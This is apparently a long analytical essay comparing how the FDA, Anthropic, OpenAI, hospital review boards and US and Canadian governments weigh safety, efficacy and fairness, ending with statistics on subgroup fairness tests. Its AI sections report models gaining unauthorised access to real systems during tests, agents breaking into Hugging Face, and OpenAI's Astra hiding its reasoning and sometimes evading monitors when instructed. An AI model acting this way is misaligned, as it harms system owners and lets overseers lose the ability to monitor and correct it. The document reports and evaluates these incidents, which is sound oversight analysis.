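The trial measured Descovy's effectiveness in ordinary use and found that offering it in this setting did little good. Most of the women had not taken their pills regularly, and the few who did had a much lower risk. The result therefore does not clearly vindicate the FDA, because it leaves open how well the drug protects a woman who takes it every day, the question the FDA had been unable to answer in 2019. None of the 2,134 women assigned to lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, became infected.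 The FDA approved lenacapavir for prevention in 2025 without excluding women.

### A cancer drug tested in one country

Sintilimab helps the immune system attack tumours. Its developers, the Chinese company Innovent and the American company Eli Lilly, applied to sell it in the United States as a treatment for a common type of lung cancer. Their main evidence was ORIENT-11, a trial of 397 patients, all in China. The median time before the cancer grew was 8.9 months in patients given sintilimab with chemotherapy and 5.0 months in those given chemotherapy alone.

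In February 2022 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies behind sintilimab should run further trials showing that the results applied to American patients. The FDA refused to approve the drug the following month. It wanted a new trial in several countries that compared sintilimab with the standard American treatment and measured how long patients lived.

The objection was only partly about who had enrolled in the trial. The Chinese trial compared sintilimab with chemotherapy alone, but American patients could already get a similar immune drug, pembrolizumab, which was known to extend survival. A trial with the same design in Ohio would have represented American patients much better, but it still would not have shown whether sintilimab was as good as pembrolizumab. The public debate was largely about diversity, which can make diversity seem a bigger reason for the refusal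 than it was.

The refusal also created a conflict between two parts of justice. Lilly had talked of charging about 40 percent less than its competitors, which could have helped patients who struggled to pay. Requiring a more representative trial protected patients from an uncertain substitute but removed the prospect of a cheaper drug. Lilly did not run the trial and gave up its rights outside China. Later follow-up of the Chinese patients found that sintilimab extended life compared with chemotherapy alone, but this did not answer the FDA's question about pembrolizumab.

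In 2023 the FDA did approve toripalimab, a similar drug from China tested mainly in Asia, for a cancer of the upper throat that is rare in the United States and had no approved immunotherapy. As with devices, the FDA accepts more uncertainty when patients have no good alternative.

### Anthropic's cost-benefit test

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 was the first under a rewritten policy that newly required the company to say whether the benefits of its work justified the risks. The report mainly concerned Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models, and of help with known chemical and biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risk from new kinds of weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19, as low "with substantial uncertainty". It concluded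 that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test".

The benefits came from Anthropic's position as one of the leading AI companies. It said this let it direct AI towards especially useful work, such as medicine and education, find out how to make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and speak to governments with more authority. Its examples included discounts of 70 to 75 percent for nonprofits, tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks, published safety research, and support for California's SB 53.

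These figures count users and discounts. The argument includes no estimate of how much better off anyone is, in lives, money or any other unit, so a reader cannot compare the benefits with the risks. The argument also includes little about who gains. Nonprofits and scientists appear as examples, but it leaves out whether the people who would suffer in a catastrophe get a reasonable share of the benefits.

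Anthropic left out the most obvious benefit, that millions of people find its products useful, because it counted only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry, and many of those people could have used a competitor's model. That was a respectable reason, and it made the list more modest. But the same approach requires an estimate of the harm Anthropic adds by pushing its competitors to go faster, and the company was much less sure of that. Others can copy its models' abilities by training on their answers, and its commercial success attracts investment to the whole field. Anthropic wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether speeding up AI raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, for instance, but might also preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states.

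The test therefore has three parts: an unmeasured benefit, a direct risk rated low or very low, and an effect on competitors that could be good or bad. The conclusion follows only if the benefit is larger than the direct risk and the effect on competitors does not reverse the result. Anthropic argues that precision is unnecessary while risks are low, and it expects this part of the report to become "more load-bearing" if they rise. An FDA reviewer would treat a device with trivial side effects the same way. But the possible harm here is very large. Anthropic has itself written that a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. At that rate, even a chance of 1 in 10,000 would mean billions of dollars in expected damage a year. Most people would call that chance low, but it would still take a substantial benefit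 to justify it.

Much of the claimed benefit also consists of reducing dangers that advanced AI creates. This can be a real benefit if other companies would create the dangers anyway, but Anthropic acknowledges that some of it depends on those companies adopting its methods. The company's value also depends on remaining at the frontier. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion. The day before, a public statement led by the Center for AI Safety criticised the company's risk-taking. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center's own newsletter. Even if Anthropic is sincere, its financial interest could make it the wrong party to judge whether society benefits from its staying in business.

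METR, an outside reviewer, examined the February report's section on automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's tests had become too easy for its models, so the company's case depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, well before it could replace researchers.

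METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the published evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. So the rating was probably right, but a reader could not have established that from Anthropic's reasons. METR reviewed only one of the risks and did not assess the benefits Anthropic had weighed against it.

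### A higher risk rating and the same conclusion

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on August 14, raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company's September system card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after several incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these incidents. In three cases, a mistake in an outside company's test setup left Claude models connected to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The testers had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards in all these cases, so the incidents are better evidence of how the models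 behave than of how well the public versions are protected.

The August report also revealed a failure that was under way when Anthropic made its February determination. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons were not running on some contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious thing in the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000. Probably none of them was building a weapon. But in February Anthropic had listed these filters among the protections behind its "very low" rating without mentioning that a large amount of traffic was bypassing them. Mowshowitz's main worry is that there may be other mistakes of the same kind.

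Anthropic again concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test, even though the misalignment rating was higher and a serious lapse had been disclosed. In Mowshowitz's summary, the new list of benefits included delaying the wide release of a model with strong hacking abilities, refusing to allow certain military and surveillance uses, and supporting safety laws. He gives the company some credit for these but doubts that it can be objective about the result. The benefits may well outweigh the extra risk, but neither report quantified them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much further the risk would have to rise to change the conclusion. In the FDA's blood test example, by contrast, readers could calculate the break-even point.

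Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, which it does not plan to release. According to Mowshowitz, it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, an Axios article, reports that, according to the company, Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to sell. This suggests that the company did not withhold it on safety grounds. Its staff use it heavily for programming and generating data.

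Keeping a model inside the company removes the risk that customers will misuse it. It does much less to reduce the risk from misalignment, since Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is more likely to come from use within the company than from outside use. The arrangement is also odd in terms of justice, because the public bears some of the risk from Model 2 while the direct benefits go to Anthropic, and there is no release decision, where people would usually expect a check.

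Outsiders had little power over these decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. METR did review the report's misalignment section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that work as "relatively lightweight" and says it relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's review.

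Anthropic addresses distribution outside the Risk Report, in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). That report has a chapter on whether everyone shares in AI's benefits, and opens with examples such as faster reports on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and more than 33,000 serious security flaws found in widely used software. These examples are better evidence of benefit than a discount for nonprofits. They would be even more useful in the Risk Report, where readers could compare them with the risks.

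### OpenAI's release of a model rated Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model can reach that level by finding unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and turning them into working attacks without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

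By September 1 OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, its first model with that rating. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen that test's answers in training, the company built another from 20 recent flaws in V8, widely used browser software. During this second test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it.

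OpenAI released the model two days later. Its stated reason was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it supported this mainly by comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses prohibited cyber requests designed to get round its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to attack surrounding systems when given a very hard task | 56% of tests | Never |
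| Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in over 54,000 simulated tasks | — | About half as many as Sol |

The second test was a response to an incident in which AI agents undergoing an OpenAI security test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra had not been involved.

These are large improvements, but they do not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Astra still complied with 8.5 percent of the prohibited requests. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other layers of protection, including automatic filters and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, so the real figure should be much lower, but the company does not say how low it must be. The comparison with Sol also understates Astra's risk, because a successful misuse of Astra could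 do more damage. A model could be five times harder to misuse than the last one and still be more dangerous overall if each misuse were ten times worse.

Astra was worse than Sol on one measure of safety. AI developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes down before it acts, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better at controlling what this reasoning reveals. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responds that this happened mostly under instruction and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. That is reassuring up to a point, but good behaviour in tests is somewhat weaker evidence when a model is better at hiding its intentions. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both findings, but it did not explain how much Astra's better behaviour makes up for its being harder to monitor.

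OpenAI restricted Astra's release instead of refusing it. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders, would then widen access. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

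The decision therefore gave up some efficacy and some justice for safety. A hospital's security team outside the first group gets a weaker tool than the selected testers do, though it may need the stronger one more. OpenAI believes that models like Astra should help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them, which is probably the best argument for releasing such a model. But it did not estimate this benefit or use it in the formal justification, which considered only whether the safeguards were good enough. As a result, the company does not have to defend a judgment about how many prevented attacks would justify each attack enabled, but outsiders cannot tell whether the benefit to defenders influenced the decision.

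The model's possible uses also kept changing after its release. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A drug company would normally need a new approval to sell its pill for a new purpose.

### What gave way, and who could tell

| Decision | What gave way | Restriction or refusal | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
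| Maestro, 2015 | The efficacy targets set before the trial | Approval for a limited group, with a follow-up study | Votes, weight loss and complications |
| BiDil, 2005 | Access for patients of other races | Label limited to the group in the trial | Deaths in each group |
| Descovy, 2019 | Access for women | Label excluded people at risk through vaginal sex | Votes, infections and who took part |
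| Sintilimab, 2022 | The prospect of a cheaper drug | Refusal until a new trial | The vote and the trial's design |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Unclear, because the benefits have no stated size | Work continued under safeguards | Risk ratings and some of the evidence for them |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Some usefulness and equal access | Delay, then limited access to advanced abilities | Test results, but no acceptable level of risk |

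Restrictions were much more common than refusals, and they tended to replace a problem of safety or efficacy with one of justice. To avoid giving women a drug that might not work for them, the FDA left them without it, and OpenAI limited misuse by giving its strongest tool only to selected people. In both cases, people were denied access because of a doubt they had not created. A restriction is easier to defend if someone must resolve the doubt by a certain date. Otherwise the restriction can last for years, as it did for women who might have wanted Descovy.

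The FDA didn't state the weights it used in any of its decisions either, but its file usually gives the benefit and the harm in units that a reader can compare, such as kilograms lost and complications suffered. A critic can therefore work out roughly what weight would reverse the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI published a great deal about risk and very little about the size of the benefit, so the same calculation is impossible. This is partly because AI developers have a harder task, since they are trying to estimate catastrophes that haven't happened and can't count deaths as A-HeFT did.

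These cases are memorable because the criteria conflicted, so they cannot show how often that happens or how regulators usually respond. They also cannot show that the FDA decides better than AI companies do, since a weight-loss implant and a general-purpose AI model differ in almost every relevant way. Most products probably raise no such conflict, and many of the worst never reach a public decision because their makers drop them first. Approvals are also easier to study than refusals, because the FDA kept its refusal letters confidential for most of this period. Later results do not settle whether a decision was reasonable at the time. If the women in PURPOSE 1 had taken their pills every day and stayed free of HIV, the FDA would still have had no trial evidence about women like them in 2019.

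## Hospitals and governments that screen AI for all three criteria

An AI tool that is legal to sell can still work badly in a particular hospital, perhaps because the patients are older than the people it was tested on, or because the nurses have no time to act on its alerts. Some hospitals therefore do their own reviews before using AI tools, including those the FDA cleared by comparison with older devices and those it never examined. The American and Canadian governments have told their agencies to do something similar before AI influences decisions about benefits, visas or medical care.

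### Duke Health's checkpoints

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care. According to Duke Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, the rule covers both machine learning models and simple formulas that doctors worked out from experience or published research. This is sensible because a simple formula can harm patients too, and a rule covering only "AI" would lead to arguments about what counts as AI.

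Duke's ABCDS Oversight programme takes each registered algorithm through four phases, with checkpoints where reviewers can stop it. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes the programme as a way to keep algorithms safe, equitable and of high quality.

| Phase | What happens | What reviewers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model development | Developers test the algorithm on past records | How accurate it is, overall and by group |
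| Silent evaluation | The algorithm runs on current patients, but its output does not affect their care | Whether it still works on live data |
| Effectiveness evaluation | Some clinicians start to use it | Whether it changes care |
| General deployment | Clinicians use it widely and Duke monitors it | Whether its performance declines |

In *DEPLOYR*, Stanford researchers tested whether the silent phase is useful. They used live records at Stanford Health Care to silently run 12 models that predict laboratory results. The models performed differently than they had in tests on past records, so a hospital that relied only on those tests could have approved a model that was less accurate than it looked.

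Duke also wrote a guide so that its reviewers would apply the same criteria to every algorithm. The guide covers clinical value and safety, fairness and equity, usability, transparency, and compliance with regulations. These include safety, efficacy and justice, but the guide does not specify how to weigh the three against each other. A committee makes the decision, and it would have to use its judgement if, for example, a sepsis alert saved lives overall but missed more cases in one group.

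*AEGIS* (a system for overseeing medical AI that changes after it goes on sale) contrasts Duke's committee review with its own fixed numerical limits. In a test on sepsis prediction, AEGIS sorted successive versions of a model into four categories: approve, approve with conditions, send to clinicians for review, and reject. One version got only conditional approval because the data had shifted between sites. Developers can predict the result of a rule like this much better than a committee's decision. But as with the FDA's vaccine threshold, a limit on overall performance does not protect a small group.

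### How often reviewers refuse a tool

Duke was managing 52 models when it published its framework, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. That figure shows the size of the programme, but the number of tools that reviewers rejected or sent back would be better evidence that the checkpoints stop tools from advancing.

Another large health system did report a refusal. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* lists ten deployments, two retirements and one "successful non-deployment" across nine applications. The health system uses "retirement" for tools it no longer needs and has a separate category for tools it removes because of errors or poor performance, so the two retirements were not refusals. Applications already in use when the programme began went through a shorter review.

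One refusal proves that the reviewers could reject a product, but not that they rejected as many as they should have. Developers, like makers of drugs and devices, may have dropped their weakest products before the review, which would leave fewer to reject.

The reviewers also work for the institution whose tools they review. Duke Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* names two co-chairs, the medical school's vice dean for data science and the chief quality officer of the health system's technology division. People in these jobs know how the hospital works and have the authority to stop a project. An outside consultant might lack both. But stopping a project would disappoint their colleagues, and Duke gains money and prestige when its algorithms succeed. An occasional outside review of a sample of decisions would help with this conflict of interest and cost much less than replacing the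 committee.

### Stanford's estimates of usefulness

Stanford Health Care assesses whether AI models are fair, useful and reliable (FURM). *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) describes the process. The hospital's data science team carries out an ethical review, simulates how useful the model would be, projects its costs and income, checks whether the computer systems can support it, and plans how to monitor it.

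The simulation is the most distinctive part, because an accurate model is useful only if staff can act on its results. Suppose a model flags 100 patients a week for a scan and 30 of them have the disease, but the clinic has only 20 free appointments. If the clinic picks flagged patients at random, it will find about 6 cases. With a better model that flagged only 50 patients, including the same 30, it would find about 12. Keeping the original model and opening 20 more appointments would also find about 12, and might be cheaper.

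Fairness can depend on the same details. If the clinic gives its 20 appointments to the patients who return its call first, people who can't take calls at work will be less likely to get one, even if the model is equally accurate for everyone. A reviewer who checked only the model would miss this problem. Duke Health's *Publications* lists recommendations that trace bias to workflows and implementation as well as to data.

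The team assessed six tools, and two moved on to planning and implementation. This hospital was more selective than the one above, which deployed ten tools and refused one, though the two hospitals assessed different tools. A tool can also stall for reasons unrelated to safety or fairness, such as cost. The financial projection could work against justice, since a tool that mainly helps uninsured patients may bring in little money. A hospital shouldn't deploy a tool it can't afford to run, but it would be useful to record when money was the reason.

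### Frameworks for other hospitals

Most hospitals do not have a data science team like Stanford's, so several groups have written frameworks for them. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), researchers at Wake Forest, Atrium Health and Advocate Health, present one in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*. They built it from published research, interviews and expert consensus. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* lists FAIR-AI's three components as triage, risk categories and a "Safe AI Plan". Reviewers first pick out the tools that need a close look, then decide how risky each one is, and then plan how to use it safely.

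The Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals, universities and technology companies, has published a guide and checklists that cover usefulness, fairness, safety, transparency, and security and privacy. It also worked with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, on guidance about who should be responsible for AI and how to keep monitoring it for bias.

For a sepsis alert, a reviewer using these frameworks would have to answer questions roughly like these:

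- What will a nurse do differently after an alert, and is there evidence that this helps patients?
- What happens to a patient whom the tool misses, or flags by mistake?
- Did the developer test the tool on patients like ours, and does it work equally well in each group?
- Who will check its performance after six months, and who can switch it off?

A bad answer on fairness does not automatically block a tool. Placing the tool in a higher risk category leads to more safeguards and monitoring, which may or may not fix unequal performance. The Coalition's checklists are voluntary, so it cannot stop a hospital from using a tool. A hospital could make fairness a minimum requirement by deciding in advance the largest performance gap it would accept.

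Experts agree much more about which questions to ask than about which answers should pass. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reviewed 19 frameworks and found that 17 included ethical principles or values, but the frameworks differed in how they built these into governance. Expert consensus is a good way to avoid leaving something important off a checklist, but it is weaker evidence that a hospital using the checklist will make better decisions.

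Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, tries to assign the decisions to particular leaders. The paper supplies a checklist for auditing a tool's fairness before buying it, sample contract clauses, and criteria for when a model may use race as a variable. A buyer has most of its leverage before it pays, so a hospital could refuse to sign a contract unless the vendor supplied results by race. A large chain can do this more easily than a small rural hospital, and Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small systems and for those that treat many poor patients.

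### Whether the reviews help patients

Duke Health says on its website that its guide has improved the safety, effectiveness and fairness of algorithms, but its summary there includes no figures. The claim may well be true, but readers would need a measurement from before the guide, or from a similar hospital that has no such guide, to tell how much of the improvement came from the reviews rather than from better algorithms.

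No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether this kind of screening changes results for patients. Comparing hospitals that have a review committee with hospitals that don't would be misleading, because those with committees tend to be richer and to have more specialists. A chain of ten hospitals could get better evidence by introducing the reviews at five of them, chosen at random, a year before the others, and then comparing missed diagnoses, deaths and the gaps between patient groups. It should also measure how long useful tools had to wait, because a slow review can harm patients too.

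### The American government's memo of 2024

In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It set minimum practices for federal agencies using AI that affected people's safety or rights, such as a program that flags benefit claims as fraudulent. Agencies had to follow these practices by December 1, 2024 or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

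The memo was one of the few official rules to cover safety, efficacy and justice in a single decision. An agency had to state the benefit it expected, where possible with measures such as shorter waiting times, and test the AI in realistic conditions. It was not supposed to use the AI if the tests did not show the benefit, or if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. Someone who had not helped develop the system had to review the evidence.

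For AI that affected people's rights, the agency also had to check for significant differences in performance between demographic groups. It had to reduce any such differences that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or made the government's treatment of people less equitable. If it couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI to make decisions.

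The duty to reduce disparities was broader than the duty to stop using an AI system. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly flags 1 percent of honest claimants under 60 and 3 percent of those over 60. The agency would have to try to narrow the gap. If a gap remained and the agency's lawyers concluded that it was legal, the fairness rule would not force the agency to give up the detector. Existing discrimination law set the minimum standard for justice. This standard is less demanding than many advocates would like, but it has the advantage that Congress and the courts had already set it, so agency officials did not have to invent a number.

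Like the FDA, OMB left the comparison of benefits and risks to judgement. The word "meaningfully" requires a margin but doesn't specify its size.

Under the memo, agencies normally had to let people choose a human decision where practicable, but an agency's chief AI officer could waive this requirement if the human alternative would be less fair. A caseworker, for example, may be more biased than the software. A fairness test should therefore compare an AI tool with whatever would replace it, as well as with a perfectly equal result.

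### What the 2025 memo removed

In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memo merges the two categories of AI into one called "high-impact" and keeps many of the same practices.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | State the expected benefit, and don't use the AI if tests fail to show it | State the expected benefit compared with existing processes |
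| Benefit against risk | Don't use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | A named official signs to accept the risk |
| Differences between groups | Test for them, and stop if the risk of unlawful discrimination remains | Describe possible effects on civil rights, and monitor for violations of the law |
| People affected | Consult them, and offer a human alternative where practicable | Let them submit feedback and, when appropriate, appeal |
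| Pilot projects | Follow the minimum practices in real-world use | Exempt if small, temporary and certified by the chief AI officer |

Under both memos, an agency that skips a required practice must stop using the AI unless it has a waiver. OMB removed the rules that tied the decision to the assessment's findings. An agency can now report that its fraud detector wrongly flags three times as many older people, describe a plan to deal with this, have an official sign the form, and keep using the detector. It still has to obey discrimination law, and OMB still lists fairness among the risks of using AI, but the newer memo doesn't require the agency to measure the gap.

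The signature usefully identifies one person who can later explain the decision. Comments from the independent reviewer, who works for the same agency, must reach that person before they sign. The signature works well as a check when someone is likely to ask for the explanation. Under the new memo, agencies are also asked to consider the effects of not using AI, which is reasonable if the existing process is slow or unfair.

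### Compliance in 2026

Federal agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the new practices to high-impact AI. FedScoop asked 28 of them about it and reported what it found in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Among the agencies that gave figures, the Department of Veterans Affairs had the most work to do. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, which exempted them from the requirements. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the standards. These actions suggest that the deadline had some effect.

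Other agencies' claims did not quite match their records. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but according to its inventory, the independent review was incomplete and staff were still developing the monitoring. The State Department provided no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates. The public has particular reason to want this information from Homeland Security, which uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations.

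Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two deployed uses involving Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. This may have been correct, because an assistant that drafts emails is not the main basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But agencies decide for themselves which tools need review, and that decision matters as much as the review itself.

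Agencies granted few formal waivers. One at the Department of Energy excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the tool was not classified as high-impact. Agencies had little need for waivers if they could reclassify a use, run it as a pilot or miss the deadline without an obvious penalty. The low number of waivers is only mildly reassuring because the chief AI officer, who can grant them, also has the job of promoting AI in the agency.

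Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on such practices since March 2024 and that their continued difficulty was "pretty concerning". Even full compliance would mean only that agencies had completed the steps. The reports don't include the most useful information, such as whether fewer people wrongly lost benefits.

### Canada's points score

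Canada has a weighted rule in actual use. Federal departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire, for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring, as of May 2026:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Points in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
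| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **90** |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, including consultation, checks on data quality and ways to appeal. If the department earns at least 80 percent of these points, it can deduct 15 percent from the raw score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, sets the impact level. Level I goes up to 25 percent, Level II to 50, Level III to 75 and Level IV to 100.

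The example system scores 90, or 53 percent, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it passes the 80 percent mark and the system's score falls to 76.5, which is 45 percent, or Level II. With anywhere from 0 to 61 points, it would get no deduction and the system would stay at Level III. A single point, for an extra consultation for example, can therefore lower the level.

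The level determines the safeguards, such as the kind of expert review and how closely humans must be involved, but not whether the department may use the system. Canada's immigration department (IRCC, 2023) gave one of its tools a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35 in a published assessment. These scores put the tool at Level II, so an expert had to review it. The department kept the tool's rules secret to protect the immigration system, so outsiders could not check all the answers behind the published score.

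The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a score of 30, which is Level I, for a machine learning tool that helps organise work on employment insurance claims. At that level, the assessment required neither expert review nor "Gender-based Analysis Plus", a study of how effects differ by sex and other characteristics. The project's low total score therefore exempted it from the step most likely to reveal unfairness to one group. According to the current instructions, the directive behind the questionnaire requires this analysis.

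The Treasury Board says it weighted each question by how much risk it adds or removes, and developed the tool from best practices and consultation. These are sensible ways to choose questions, but they don't explain why data should be worth 55 points and impact 52. A system that scored the maximum on every impact question and zero elsewhere would reach only 31 percent, or Level II, which the government defines as "moderate impact". No real system would score this way, but the calculation shows how far low technical scores can offset serious effects on people. The 80 percent mark and the 15 percent deduction also have no stated justification, and they determine the example system's level. These weights are arbitrary in that case, by the definition used earlier.

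The government has changed the tool as it learned more. An earlier version had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team in charge calls the tool a work in progress. The government publishes both the scoring rules and the results, so critics can recalculate a level under different weights, which they cannot do when a committee decides in private. A badly chosen weight also does less damage here than in an approval decision, because it usually leads to too much or too little review.

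If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. This seems hard to defend, because on a risk question it treats ignorance as evidence of safety. If the team in the example didn't know the answers to questions that account for 10 of its 90 points, its system would score 80, or 47 percent, and drop to Level II without any mitigation. The department must complete the questionnaire again before it launches the system, and should know more by then, but giving unknown answers the highest score would encourage it to find out sooner.

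## What statistics allow a fairness test to show

Canada's questionnaire counts an unknown answer as evidence of safety, and a fairness test can similarly lead decision-makers to mistake a lack of data for evidence of fairness. If few members of a group took part in a trial, a comparison between them and everyone else will usually find no significant difference, even if the groups differ. The amount of data available on each group therefore partly determines how demanding a justice criterion can be.

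### Passing every test

When researchers have to estimate a product's scores from data, a floor rule requires the product to pass a separate statistical test for each score. Statisticians call the combined test an intersection-union test. The power of each test is the chance that a good enough product passes it. Suppose a product is good enough on safety, efficacy and justice, and the three tests are independent. If each test has 80 percent power, the product passes all three only 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If each has 90 percent power, it passes all three 73 percent of the time.

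If a good product is to have an 80 percent chance of passing three independent tests, each test needs about 93 percent power, which takes roughly 50 percent more participants than 80 percent power. In practice the results may be correlated, because the same patients contribute to all three tests. Three tests with 80 percent power each could pass a good product anywhere from 40 to 80 percent of the time, depending on how often their failures coincide.

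The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) rejects making each test even slightly easier when a drug must succeed on two measures, because a drug that works on only one would pass too often. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. Each test usually has a 2.5 percent limit on the chance of wrongly finding a benefit, so a drug that does nothing would pass two independent tests only 0.06 percent of the time. Allowing about 16 percent on each test would bring the overall chance back to 2.5 percent, but a drug that was excellent for pain and useless for nausea would then pass about 16 percent of the time. The same objection applies to a product that is excellent on average and useless for one group.

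A strict justice criterion might require a treatment to work in every group. *Sample Size Requirements to Test Subgroup-Specific Treatment Effects in Cluster-Randomized Trials* applies the all-or-nothing test in this way. With five groups and 80 percent power in each, a treatment that works for everyone would pass 33 percent of the time. To reach that power, each group needs about as many participants as a whole trial of the average effect.

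### Comparing one group with another

A less strict criterion asks only whether the effect differs between two groups. Suppose a trial gives a drug to half of its N participants, and individual results have the same variance, σ², in every group. The average effect is the difference between two means, each based on N/2 people, so the variance of the estimate is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

If the smaller group makes up a share p of the participants, the effect within it has a variance of 4σ²/(pN). The effect in everyone else has a variance of 4σ²/((1 − p)N). The variance of the difference between the two effects is the sum:

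4σ²/(pN) + 4σ²/((1 − p)N) = 4σ²/(p(1 − p)N)

Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013) derive the same formula in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*. If a proportion p of participants belongs to one of two groups, the variance of the estimated difference between the groups' treatment effects is 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large as the variance of the estimated average effect. A trial therefore needs 1/(p(1 − p)) times as many people to detect a difference as large as the average effect as it needs to detect the average effect itself. Detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many people as detecting the full difference.

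The table shows this for a trial that needs 1,000 people to detect its average effect.

| Smaller group's share | People needed if the difference equals the average effect | People needed if it is half the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 13% | 8,800 | 35,400 |
| 4.5% | 23,300 | 93,100 |

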